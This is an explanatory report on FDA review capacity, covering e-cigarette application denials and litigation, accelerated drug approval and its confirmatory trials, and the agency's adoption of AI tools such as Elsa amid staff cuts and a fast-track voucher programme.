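The companies argued that the FDA had changed the rules after they applied. Before the deadline, the FDA had told them that it didn't expect to need long-term studies in every case and that their marketing plans for keeping products away from teenagers would be important. It then denied their applications for lacking strong studies and, to save time, didn't read the marketing plans. The FDA replied that it had never promised to accept weak evidence and that no marketing plan it had seen would have reduced teenage use enough to change the result.

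A quick check can also miss evidence in an application. In October 2021 the FDA withdrew its denial of products from Turning Point Brands after finding that the company's applications contained randomised trials that reviewers hadn't properly assessed.

Most federal appeals courts that heard these challenges sided with the FDA, including the Third, Fourth, Seventh, Ninth and District of Columbia Circuits. The Eleventh Circuit set aside several denials in 2022 because the agency had ignored the marketing plans. In January 2024, the Fifth Circuit ruled by ten votes to six that the FDA had misled applicants about the evidence they needed.

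The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the Fifth Circuit's decision in April 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. It held that the denials were consistent enough with the FDA's earlier guidance, which had left the agency room to decide what evidence would be enough. But the Court didn't approve of skipping the marketing plans. It told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the FDA's argument that any mistake in skipping them made no difference to the outcome.

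The ruling gives agencies a fair amount of freedom to reject applications in bulk over one missing piece of evidence. Announcing the decisive test before the deadline would still have been better, because serious companies could have run the studies and some of the others might not have applied.

Despite the mass denials, many shops were still selling unauthorised flavoured e-cigarettes in July 2025. By then the FDA had authorised 39 e-cigarette products, all tobacco or menthol flavoured. That September, officials announced that they had seized 4.7 million unauthorised e-cigarettes in Chicago. In February 2026, GAO reported that the FDA still couldn't charge e-cigarette makers fees. The FDA's tobacco staff had grown to 1,311 by fiscal 2024, but officials said in January 2025 that they were still struggling to recruit and keep people.

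### When a quick filter is worth it

A filter's value depends on how many applications it stops:

average time per application = quick check + share that passes × full review

Suppose the quick check takes one hour and the full review takes 500. If only 1% of applications pass the check, as might happen with near-free filings of mostly low quality, the average time per application is 1 + 0.01 × 500 = 6 hours. If 97% pass, as with generic drugs in fiscal 2025, the average is 1 + 0.97 × 500 = 486 hours, which is less than 3% below the 500 hours needed without the check. Generic applications require a fee and a good deal of laboratory work, and most of their faults are fixable, so the FDA saves more time by giving clear advice than by refusing files at the start.

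Delay also affects the two groups of companies differently. A generic drug can't go on sale until the FDA approves it, so its maker wants a quick decision. An e-cigarette company that could keep selling during the review had a strong reason to file even a weak application before the deadline, and little reason to hurry afterwards.

AI tools will probably make completeness checks less useful, because they make it easy to fill in every form and write a plausible answer to every question. A company can't run a real clinical trial that way, so checking for evidence that is expensive to produce should hold up better. Reviewers would still need to confirm that the trial took place.

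## Accelerated approval: market first, confirm later

A review body can also decide sooner by granting conditional approval, which requires only part of the evidence at first. The FDA does this mainly through accelerated approval, which lets companies sell drugs for serious diseases before showing that patients feel better or live longer.

Accelerated approval came out of the AIDS crisis. Many people with AIDS expected to die before trials could show which drugs extended life, and in 1988 activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand earlier access. In 1991 the agency approved the HIV drug didanosine largely because it raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The FDA wrote this kind of approval into its rules the following year.

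A CD4 count is a surrogate measure, a test result or scan that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. The usual surrogate for cancer drugs is the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Ordinary approval requires proof that a drug helps patients, but accelerated approval requires only an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit. Neither the law nor the FDA defines how likely that has to be, as the inspector general of the FDA's parent department pointed out in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025).

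In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial, a later study that tests whether patients benefit. If they do, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to regular approval. If they don't, it can withdraw the approval. Each approval covers one use of a drug, so a cancer drug can lose its approval for one kind of tumour and keep it for another.

The FDA granted accelerated approval to the lung cancer drug Zepzelca in June 2020 because it shrank tumours in patients whose cancer had grown despite chemotherapy. The agency originally expected a confirmatory result by February 2021, but the deciding trial's results came in June 2026. The trial enrolled 724 people, and median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on older chemotherapy, according to *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026). The FDA withdrew the approval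 for these patients on 30 September 2026, after the drug had been on the market for more than six years. Zepzelca caused far fewer serious side effects than the older chemotherapy, so some patients might reasonably have chosen it anyway.

### A second review later

Accelerated approval mostly saves the time spent waiting for patients' outcomes. It doesn't save much of the reviewers' time, because they still have to judge the early evidence, keep track of the confirmatory trial and then judge its results. A regulator short of reviewers can use it to postpone work but not avoid it.

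Little's law applies to these unfinished checks too. If an agency grants 20 conditional approvals a year and each takes four years to settle, it will have 80 open at any time. If AI doubled the number of approvals and the trials took just as long, it would have 160. Applicants would have little reason to complain about this backlog, because their drugs would already be on sale, but patients would be taking those drugs while still waiting for the results.

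Delaying the second check is only worthwhile if the check happens and the agency can act on the result, because otherwise conditional approval is just a lower standard.

### How many drugs pass the second check

In the 2022 report *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services counted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of the 35 had trials that were between five and nearly 12 years late. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with late trials.

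A trial can be late even when the company isn't stalling. BioPharma Dive reported that two of the main causes of delay were changes in the standard treatment, which can make a trial's comparison group out of date, and the sale of a drug to another company.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for more than five years each after the FDA granted them accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of these uses and neither for 19. The other seven had no results yet.

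The FDA's decisions were more favourable than the trial results. It had withdrawn ten of the 46 uses and left seven pending after a median of 6.3 years, according to *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a summary from the American Association for Cancer Research. It had converted the other 29 to regular approval, so it must have converted at least nine without a demonstrated gain in survival or quality of life.

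AACR also reported that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 for drugs approved over this period. These figures may overstate the improvement. The FDA's list of withdrawals contains only one cancer use approved in 2013, so the starting figure seems to rest on a single drug. Drugs approved in 2017 also hadn't been on sale long enough to be withdrawn after ten years.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period, with 166 cancer uses approved from 1992 to 2022. The median time was 3.1 years to confirmation and 3.8 years to withdrawal. These medians exclude the 34 uses still pending in August 2024, so they understate how long the process takes.

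By July 2026, FDA's *Verified Clinical Benefit* listed 125 cancer uses whose benefit the agency had confirmed, and FDA's *Ongoing* listed another 56 as pending, including Zepzelca. A version of FDA's *Withdrawn* that runs to November 2024 lists 31 withdrawals. At least four more have followed, counting Zepzelca and three that IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, found in the FDA's later tables.

| Source | Approvals covered | Confirmed | Withdrawn | Pending |
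|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46 cancer uses, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 cancer uses, 1992–2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| FDA lists, 2026 | about 215 cancer uses since 1992 | 58% | 16% | 26% |

The pending share is highest in the last row partly because that row includes drugs approved in the past year or two. But 18 of the 56 pending uses were past the original due date for their final report. The oldest is Folotyn, a lymphoma drug that the FDA approved in 2009 and whose final report was due in 2017. Several of the others were only a few months late, and some companies may have submitted results that the FDA was still reviewing.

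### Confirming one surrogate with another

A regular approval doesn't always mean a drug extends life. Liu and colleagues found that 29 of 48 conversions to regular approval relied on surrogate measures again. The second surrogate is often the time until the cancer grows, which is closer to what patients care about than tumour shrinkage but isn't survival. Of the 102 confirmed uses that Tibau and colleagues studied, only 34 had shown a survival gain.

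There are fair reasons for this. Survival can take many years to measure, and patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides any difference in survival. Delaying tumour growth may also spare patients pain. But a second surrogate, like a second AI checker, can't correct an error it shares with the first.

A surrogate is valid only if a drug's effect on it predicts the drug's effect on patients. Longer survival among patients whose tumours shrink doesn't establish this, because those patients may have been healthier to begin with. Researchers therefore compare many past trials to see whether drugs with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on survival. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that this relationship is weak to moderate for the usual cancer surrogates.

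### Makena: four years to withdraw a drug

Makena was a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had previously had a premature baby. In a trial of 463 women, 37% of those who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on this early measure, but the company still had to show that babies were healthier.

The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women, and its results were reported in 2019. Births before 35 weeks were almost as common with Makena (11.0%) as with placebo (11.5%). Serious health problems affected 5.6% of newborns in the Makena group and 5.0% in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

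The FDA's outside advisers voted nine to seven in October 2019 to withdraw Makena, and the agency proposed withdrawal a year later. The company used its right to a hearing, which took place in October 2022, and the advisers voted 14 to one for withdrawal. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023. Makena had been on sale for 12 years, including four after the trial failed.

The company reasonably argued that the drug might still help higher-risk American women, since most of the women in the second trial lived in Russia and Ukraine and had a much lower risk of premature birth than those in the first. But the trial had recruited abroad largely because American doctors were already using the treatment, and few of their patients wanted to risk getting a placebo. Early approval had made the confirmatory trial harder to run, and the company could then use the trial's weaknesses to defend the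 approval.

### Aduhelm: approval against the advisers' view

Biogen's antibody Aduhelm removes amyloid plaques, which are protein clumps in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two nearly identical trials and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. When more data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, but the other trial showed no benefit.

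In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial was enough to show that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. FDA officials had told them that the agency wasn't treating amyloid as a surrogate. In June 2021, the FDA granted Aduhelm accelerated approval because it reduced amyloid, and it gave Biogen until 2030 to submit the final report of a confirmatory trial.

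A congressional investigation criticised the FDA's procedures, and the agency's own internal review found that its collaboration with Biogen "exceeded the norm in some respects." In 2022, Medicare decided to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Sales were tiny, and in January 2024 Biogen dropped the drug and ended the confirmatory trial. Medicare had limited the damage before the FDA could make its second check.

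Amyloid turned out to be a better surrogate than the critics expected, though not necessarily for Aduhelm. The FDA gave accelerated approval to a similar antibody, Leqembi, in January 2023. It granted regular approval six months later, after a trial of about 1,800 people in which the drug slowed decline by 27%. Some doctors doubt that patients would notice a difference that small. The worst mistake with Aduhelm was probably the nine-year deadline for the confirmatory trial, because it would have let Biogen sell the drug for that long without establishing whether it worked.

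The inspector general checked 24 accelerated approvals for similar problems and found them in three: Aduhelm, Makena and eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease whose confirmatory trial is running late. In each case, the FDA approved the drug despite concerns from its reviewers or advisers. This sample can't show how common such problems are, because the inspectors chose ten of the drugs after people they interviewed had raised concerns.

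### Are patients better off?

The best argument for accelerated approval is Gleevec, which transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia. The FDA approved it for advanced cases in May 2001, two and a half years before confirming the benefit. Two lung cancer drugs also reached patients early, Keytruda by about a year and Tagrisso by about 16 months. Many patients with these cancers would have died waiting for the final results.

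Naci and colleagues tried to add up the gains and costs of accelerated approval for Medicare patients. They studied 90 cancer uses approved from 2012 to 2020 and estimated that 178,708 people received the drugs for those uses before the FDA confirmed or withdrew the approvals. Using survival figures from the trials, they modelled how much longer patients lived than they would have on standard treatment. The estimated gain was 76,164 life-years, or about five months per patient.

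Three uses of drugs for melanoma and lung cancer accounted for 68% of the gain. Nearly half of the 90 uses produced no gain. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year, but the cost per life-year ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. About 17% of patients took drugs for uses that the FDA later withdrew, and by 2020 the share was 26%.

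The life-year total is a rough estimate. When a drug had several similar uses, the researchers assigned all its patients to the one with the largest survival gain, which raises the total. They also counted no gain for drugs without survival data, which lowers it. The method credits accelerated approval with all the benefit of a good drug until the FDA confirms it, so the programme looks more beneficial when a company takes longer to finish its trial. When Naci and colleagues limited early access to 17 months, a typical length for a confirmatory trial, the cost per life-year fell to about $179,000.

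A simple formula shows what the overall balance depends on:

net benefit = (share that work × yearly benefit × years gained) − (share that fail × yearly harm × years until withdrawal)

A failed drug's yearly harm includes its side effects and the better treatments that patients missed. Of the 132 cancer uses that Tibau and colleagues could classify, 77% were confirmed, after a median of 3.1 years, and 23% were withdrawn, after a median of 3.8 years. The expected benefit is therefore 0.77 × 3.1 = 2.4 times a good drug's yearly benefit, and the expected harm is 0.23 × 3.8 = 0.87 times a failed drug's yearly harm. Accelerated approval does more good than harm unless a failed drug's yearly harm is nearly three times a good drug's yearly benefit. If withdrawals took 12 years, as with Makena, it would do more harm than good even if the yearly harm and benefit were about equal.

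The answer also depends on what counts as working. If only the 34 uses with a proven survival gain count, and the other confirmed drugs neither help nor harm patients, the first part falls to 0.26 × 2.15 = 0.55. The programme then does more good than harm only if a failed drug's yearly harm is less than about two-thirds of a good drug's yearly benefit. Counting only survival gains is too harsh, because some of the other confirmed drugs help patients in other ways, but it shows why the two sides can disagree about the same record.

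### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the rules in December 2022, after the inspector general's report and the investigation of Aduhelm. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, or to start within a set time afterwards. It can also withdraw an approval through a faster procedure. The law created a council within the FDA to keep the agency's use of accelerated approval consistent.

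Starting the trial early seems to speed up confirmation a lot. Tibau and colleagues found that confirmation took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was under way at approval and 5.6 years when it wasn't. This may be partly because companies with promising drugs start their trials sooner. The new power also can't change much for cancer drugs, because 79% of the uses eventually confirmed already had a trial running when the FDA approved them.

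Recent approvals suggest that starting confirmatory trials early is now close to standard. The FDA's list of cancer drugs with confirmation pending includes ten uses approved between May 2025 and May 2026. The FDA describes the confirmatory trial as ongoing for six of them and tells the company to "complete" one for three others. The longest deadline for these trials is about six years, compared with nearly nine for Aduhelm.

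The FDA first used the faster withdrawal procedure against Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. It approved Pepaxto in February 2021 and issued a safety alert that July, as AJMC (2025) reported. The company stopped American sales in October 2021 but later fought the withdrawal. The FDA made its final decision in February 2024, 14 months after the reform became law. The withdrawal was faster than Makena's, but still slow for a drug that was no longer sold in the United States.

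Most withdrawals don't need a formal dispute. The FDA lists eight cancer uses withdrawn by the end of 2020 and 23 withdrawn from 2021 to November 2024, and 14 of those 23 came before the new law. In 2021 the FDA began reviewing what it called "dangling" approvals, which remained in force although confirmatory trials had failed to show a benefit. The Cancer Letter's *FDA’s review of “dangling indications” continues beyond PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs* described the review's expansion to other drugs. Staff attention and pressure on companies seem to have mattered at least as much as new legal powers.

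The council has had less visible effect. It met twice in 2023 and published a one-page report, then met three times in 2024. The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to the council. The FDA disagreed and had not adopted the recommendation when the inspector general closed it in May 2026.

### Less evidence for ordinary approvals

The FDA now also gives many regular approvals on less evidence than it used to. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed all new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that since 2017 they have most often had one supporting study. In 2024, more than two-thirds of new drugs relied on a single study, according to KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026).

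One large, careful trial can be more convincing than two small ones. But a company with a regular approval isn't automatically required to run a confirmatory trial, so if the single study was misleading, there may be no planned second check. In November 2025, FDA leaders also described a "plausible mechanism" route for treatments tailored to very rare genetic diseases. Success in a few patients could be enough for approval, and the company would collect more data afterwards. A conventional trial is impossible for a disease that affects a handful of people, so the alternative to weak evidence may be no treatment. The agency's new fast-track vouchers instead shorten the review.

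Even when the FDA orders a study after a regular approval, it may not get one in time. In 2021 it approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its experts objected to the limited safety data, and it required a safety study of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the company had enrolled 21 four years later. Liver damage was one of the risks the study was supposed to measure, and by then the FDA had identified dozens of cases possibly or probably linked to the drug. Hilzenrath found that hundreds of other required studies were behind schedule.

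### What conditional approval needs

The first requirement is an early measure that has predicted real benefits before. The FDA now has more than 150 settled cancer cases that it could use to check which early measures do this, and it could demand more evidence before approval for those that don't. A new kind of product has no such record, so its early approvals should be few and easy to reverse.

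Someone also has to pay for the follow-up and be able to carry it out. Drug companies pay for confirmatory trials, but once a drug is on sale they gain little from a quick answer, and patients have less reason to join. Enrolling most of the patients before approval solves much of this problem. Companies can also test the drug in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, for whom it isn't yet approved, which FDA's *Project Confirm* describes as common for cancer drugs. Applying the result to the sicker patients covered by the original approval adds some uncertainty. The regulator also needs money for its share of the work, and for a decade the FDA's user fees couldn't pay for monitoring after approval.

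The deadline for a confirmatory trial should be as short as the trial allows. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, a study of 38 drugs approved from 2012 to 2017, found that the FDA gave companies a median of 49 months to finish their confirmatory trials. The trials that had finished by 2020 took a median of 16 months after approval. That figure excludes the slower trials that were still unfinished, but the gap suggests that some deadlines could have been much shorter. Companies that miss a deadline should also face a penalty, such as a lower price from public insurers until the results arrive.

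Finally, the regulator has to be able to withdraw an approval without years of argument. This can be quick when the company agrees, as with Zepzelca, which lost its approval less than four months after its trial results came out. Doctors can also act on bad trial results before the regulator does. Craven (2025) reported in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* that use of several cancer drugs fell after their confirmatory trials failed, even though doctors could still prescribe them. A withdrawn drug can also return to the market. According to AACR's *FDA Approvals in Oncology*, the myeloma drug Blenrep lost its accelerated approval in 2023 and returned in late 2025 as part of a combination that had beaten standard treatment in a trial.

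It would help to make approvals expire unless regulators renew them. An American accelerated approval stays in force until the FDA or the company ends it, so delay favours the company. In the European Union, a conditional approval lasts one year unless regulators renew it. They can keep renewing the approval of a weak drug, but they have to make that decision every year, and a company that wants to keep selling has a reason to produce its data. Expiry works only if a regulator can withdraw the product, which is possible for drugs and for AI models that run on a developer's own servers, but not for models that people have already downloaded.

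## The FDA's own use of AI since 2025

In 2025 the FDA lost about a fifth of its staff, gave its remaining employees an AI assistant, and began promising some companies a decision within two months. AI may eventually lead to many more drugs for the agency to review, but so far the staff cuts seem to have strained it more than any increase in workload caused by AI.

### Cheap candidates, expensive trials

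AI is making candidate drugs much cheaper to find. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, although specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News (November 2026) in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*. If every design had the same 11% chance, a laboratory would need only 26 of them to be 95% sure of getting at least one that binds:

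1 − 0.89²⁶ ≈ 0.95

Some targets are harder and would take more attempts. A protein that binds its target may still fail as a medicine because it does nothing useful in the body, causes harm or can't be manufactured reliably.

Companies need human trials to find out, and trials take most of the time and money. According to *Novel Drug and Biologic Development*, from the US policy institute American Action Forum, discovery can take more than four years and accounts for about 30% of research costs, while trials can take eight or nine years and account for about two-thirds. If AI made discovery free, the same budget would pay for about 1.4 times as many drugs (1/0.7), and most of them would still spend years in trials before the FDA received a final application.

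The increase could be much larger if AI's candidates fail less often. Most drugs that enter human testing fail, and companies pay for those trials too. If twice as many candidates succeeded, trial spending per approved drug would halve, to about a third of today's total cost per drug. If discovery were also free, the same budget would pay for about three times as many drugs. A large increase in applications therefore depends more on raising the success rate than on lowering the cost of discovery.

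FDA figures so far don't show a surge in submissions driven by AI. The agency has approved an average of just under 56 new drugs and biological products a year since 2015, with some ups and downs. Approval counts could miss a growing queue of applications, but other figures don't suggest a surge either. Vid Desai, a former chief information officer at the FDA, estimates that total submissions doubled over the past 20 years and will probably double again over the next 20, which is growth of only about 3.5% a year (Borfitz, 2026, *Insider Views on the FDA's Evolving Relationship with AI*). New applications for generic drugs have fallen since 2020.

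AI has changed the content of applications more than their number. In June 2026, FDA officials described a growing number of submissions that use both AI and data from ordinary medical care, according to RAPS. Companies use AI, for example, to recruit patients for trials and to simulate comparison groups for diseases so rare that a normal trial is impractical, so reviewers have to judge the model as well as the drug.

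The USC Schaeffer Center's *Invest in FDA’s Use and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* forecasts a substantial rise in applications as developers adopt AI. This is reasonable, and the FDA should get some warning, because a surge of candidates would appear in requests to begin human trials years before final review.

### The staff cuts

The FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), dismissed about 3,500 of the agency's employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some of them in May, according to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026). *FDA in the “Computer Age”*, a bulletin from the law firm AGG, put the dismissals at about 20% of the workforce. Many others chose to leave, and by January 2026 the drug centre had lost 20% of its staff in a year to retirements, buyouts and resignations, according to the Associated Press report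 *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026).

If a fifth of the reviewers leave, the others must each do 25% more to handle the same workload. An AI tool would have to cut the average time per application by 20% to restore the old capacity. If the tool helps with only a third of a reviewer's work, it has to cut the time for that third by 60%, after counting the time spent checking its output.

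The agency was still rebuilding in November 2026, with more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed the new AI tools, had left in May, and the chief AI officer and acting chief information officer left around the same time. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA AI policy official, said it was unclear who now governed the agency's AI efforts (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). In December Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time, and some analysts expect no permanent commissioner before President Trump's term ends (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

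### Elsa and the agents

In June 2025, the FDA released Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, to its staff. In a review, Elsa can summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help staff assess the plan for a clinical trial. It also helps the agency choose which sites to inspect first. Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, proposed going further by having AI make a "first-pass" review of applications, which can run to more than 500,000 pages, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews*.

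In December 2025 the FDA gave its staff AI agents, which can plan and carry out several steps of a task. Staff can choose to use them to manage meetings, work on pre-approval reviews and validate reports, according to BioSpace's *FDA Rolls Out Agentic Models in Bid to ‘Modernize’ Regulatory Workflows*.

Early versions of Elsa could work only with documents that staff found and uploaded. In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 separate collections of applications and other data. Athni gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who needs the company's earlier submissions, files on similar devices, the main clinical trial and reports of injuries. The reviewer used to look for these in several separate systems and can now search for them all in one place. Staff can also build their own agents, draft documents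 and make charts.

The FDA says its experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". If they literally did this, AI would save little time, because someone who rereads every source behind a summary hardly needs the summary. Reviewers presumably check some outputs more closely than others, which makes automation bias possible, and the FDA doesn't explain in its announcement how they should choose which outputs to check closely.

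Staff said that the first version of Elsa invented studies and misrepresented real ones. When users asked it to name the FDA's leaders, it listed people who had already left. One insider told NBC News that its summaries of approved products were at best partly accurate. These are anecdotes from 2025, and the agency has since moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini, so they are weak evidence of how often the current version is wrong. Athni worries more that an error in finding or summarising data could now pass into every later document that relies on it.

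### What the agency has measured

The number of AI uses the FDA reported rose by 148% between 2024 and 2025, according to a Bipartisan Policy Center study that Bilodeau cites. In April 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told Congress that more than 90% of the FDA's reviewers were using AI tools, as the law firm Hogan Lovells noted. That figure would include reviewers who use Elsa only to tidy up emails.

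The FDA's most specific claim about efficiency is about office work. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes an official as saying that AI had made the processing of public-records requests 85% more efficient. If this means that staff handle 85% more requests per hour, each request takes 46% less time. The FDA receives about 12,000 requests a year, and at the current growth rate of 20% a year, the added requests would cancel out the gain in a little over three years. If it means that each request takes 85% less time, this would take about ten years.

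The FDA has not published an evaluation of whether Elsa makes drug reviews faster or more accurate. Before Elsa existed, Lewis (2024) proposed such a test in *Improving Regulator Capacity through Artificial Intelligence*, a memo for the think tank Institute for Progress. The agency would run AI-assisted reviews of drugs it had already approved and compare them with the decisions of human reviewers working alone.

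The test would be better if it also included rejected applications, because an assistant whose assessments match every approval might be missing faults. The FDA has now published most of its rejection letters, which list the faults its reviewers found. The test would have to use cases that weren't in the model's training data, or a good score might reflect memorization. It should also record how long reviewers spend checking the AI's work.

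### Decisions in one to two months

In June 2025 Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promises a decision on selected drugs in one to two months, compared with the normal target of six to ten. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five grounds for choosing a drug. Three are medical, such as a public health crisis or a large unmet need, and the other two are making drugs in the United States and making them more affordable.

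By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 national priority vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs that received them, several at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have, according to a summary of a Reuters investigation (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). CSPI (2026), a consumer group that opposes the programme, calculated how long the first seven approvals took.

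| Product | Use | Days from voucher to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Bizengri | Bile duct cancer | 3 |
| Augmentin XR | Bacterial infections | 54 |
| Tecvayli combination | Multiple myeloma | 80 |
| Hernexeos | Lung cancer | 112 |
| Wegovy, higher dose | Obesity | 133 |
| Foundayo | Obesity | 146 |
| Otarmeni | Genetic hearing loss | 189 |

The average is 102 days, and only two products took less than two months. But these figures don't measure review time, because a company can wait up to two years after getting a voucher before it applies, and the FDA must have almost finished reviewing Bizengri before it announced the drug's voucher. CSPI reasonably asked the agency to publish the time from application to decision.

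CSPI found that at least nine of the 22 drugs were already in another expedited or special programme, so some would have moved quickly anyway. The FDA attributes the shorter reviews to closer contact with companies and to reading parts of an application as they arrive. Neither adds reviewers, so other applicants may have had to wait longer. According to press reports that CSPI cites, the FDA's dermatology division at one point had to work only on bitopertin, a voucher drug for a rare blood disorder.

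### Who chooses and who decides

CSPI found no stated reason for 13 of the 22 vouchers. Ten went to drugs from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. Perrone reported that FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk in time for a news conference where Trump announced price cuts on their obesity drugs.

Lewis notes that an older kind of voucher, created by Congress, speeds up a review by four months, and that companies can sell it for around $100 million. The new vouchers can't be sold, but at the same rate, saving eight months would be worth about $200 million to the company. Officials gave away something this valuable without always explaining why, which created a risk of favouritism even if every chosen drug deserved priority.

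Accounts conflict over who makes the final decision. The FDA says that review teams reach their own recommendations, discuss them with a council of senior officials and leave the decision to the relevant centre, under its normal procedures. Perrone, who spoke to seven current or recently departed employees, reports that people familiar with the process said senior leaders approved the drugs by a committee vote in which the reviewers had no say. Two senior officials, including Brenner, declined to sign approvals because they doubted the programme was legal.

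Some reviewers also described pressure to skip steps. Lilly wanted the usual 60-day completeness check for its obesity pill done in one week, and the agency agreed to two weeks. One person involved said chemistry data seemed to be missing and that a senior official had told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. HHS said the programme put scientific review first and reviewers could adjust the timelines.

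In January 2026, Reuters reported that four drug reviews under the FDA's voucher program had run past their target dates. Reviewers delayed Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield after a patient died while taking it, and bitopertin over concerns about its trial data and potential for abuse. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor, found the delays reassuring, although she objected to political involvement in choosing the drugs. As of May, the Center for Science in the Public Interest listed bitopertin as not approved.

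Several former FDA leaders were harsher. In *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says*, Sutter (2026) reported that Richard Pazdur, who led the agency's cancer work, said the programme had broken the barrier between political appointees and review decisions. RAPS reported that Peter Stein, who ran the office that reviews new drugs, called the one- to two-month target almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". Dan Troy, the agency's top lawyer under George W. Bush, replied that the law lets the commissioner reorganise reviews, but warned that a programme without formal rules might not last.

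He seems to have been right. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left and that the council has stopped meeting. Career scientists are again setting the timelines for the nine remaining drugs. HHS insists that the pilot is continuing. At a public hearing in June, even some industry groups had asked for a pause, BioSpace reported. Companies like fast reviews, but they also need to know the rules and to know that a later administration won't question the approval.

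### Missed deadlines

The FDA missed several ordinary review deadlines in the first half of 2025, including those for GSK's lung-disease drug Nucala and Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine, but a few late decisions don't show that the agency fell short of its 90% goal. The delays Reuters reported in January 2026 were measured against the much shorter voucher targets, so they aren't evidence of missed statutory or user-fee deadlines.

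Meeting deadlines may also be a poor measure of the effects of the staff cuts. Managers can keep meeting them by moving people from other work, and Bilodeau reported in November 2026 that drug developers were finding the agency harder to deal with. Less advice before submission would probably mean more rework.

### More money, more AI or more experts

Lewis argues that AI is a more sustainable way to add capacity than higher user fees. She writes in her memo that the average new drug application is about two million pages long and that the FDA can't keep hiring to match a boom in biotechnology. AI could take over document checks and cross-referencing, giving reviewers more time for judgment and for advising companies. Her case is plausible, particularly since the proposed fee agreement for 2028–2032 provides for less hiring. AI can also search for things a person would probably never have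 time to check. The USC Schaeffer Center suggests using it to detect falsified trial data.

Critics fear that the FDA is using automation to make up for the experts it has lost. AGG's lawyers warned in 2025 that combining job cuts with AI could weaken oversight, especially of complex products. Athni adds that reviewers who rely on AI to read and summarise evidence may gradually lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. Khushboo Sharma, a former deputy director of operations in the FDA's new-drugs office, said at the conference Borfitz covered that the agency should invest in people before platforms, because "you can’t train a generation of reviewers overnight."

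These views conflict less than they seem to. Lewis wanted AI to help existing reviewers, under human oversight and after a test. The FDA introduced it during a mass departure of staff and without publishing a test. A good tool could still help a smaller staff, but the agency would rely on it most in the areas that had lost the people best able to check its output.

Desai points out that Congress gives the FDA funds it must spend within a year, and late budgets can leave as little as three months to do so. That schedule suits small purchases better than AI systems that take years to build. The USC Schaeffer Center suggests asking industry for some of the money in fee negotiations, which would give companies a say in the tools used to review their products.

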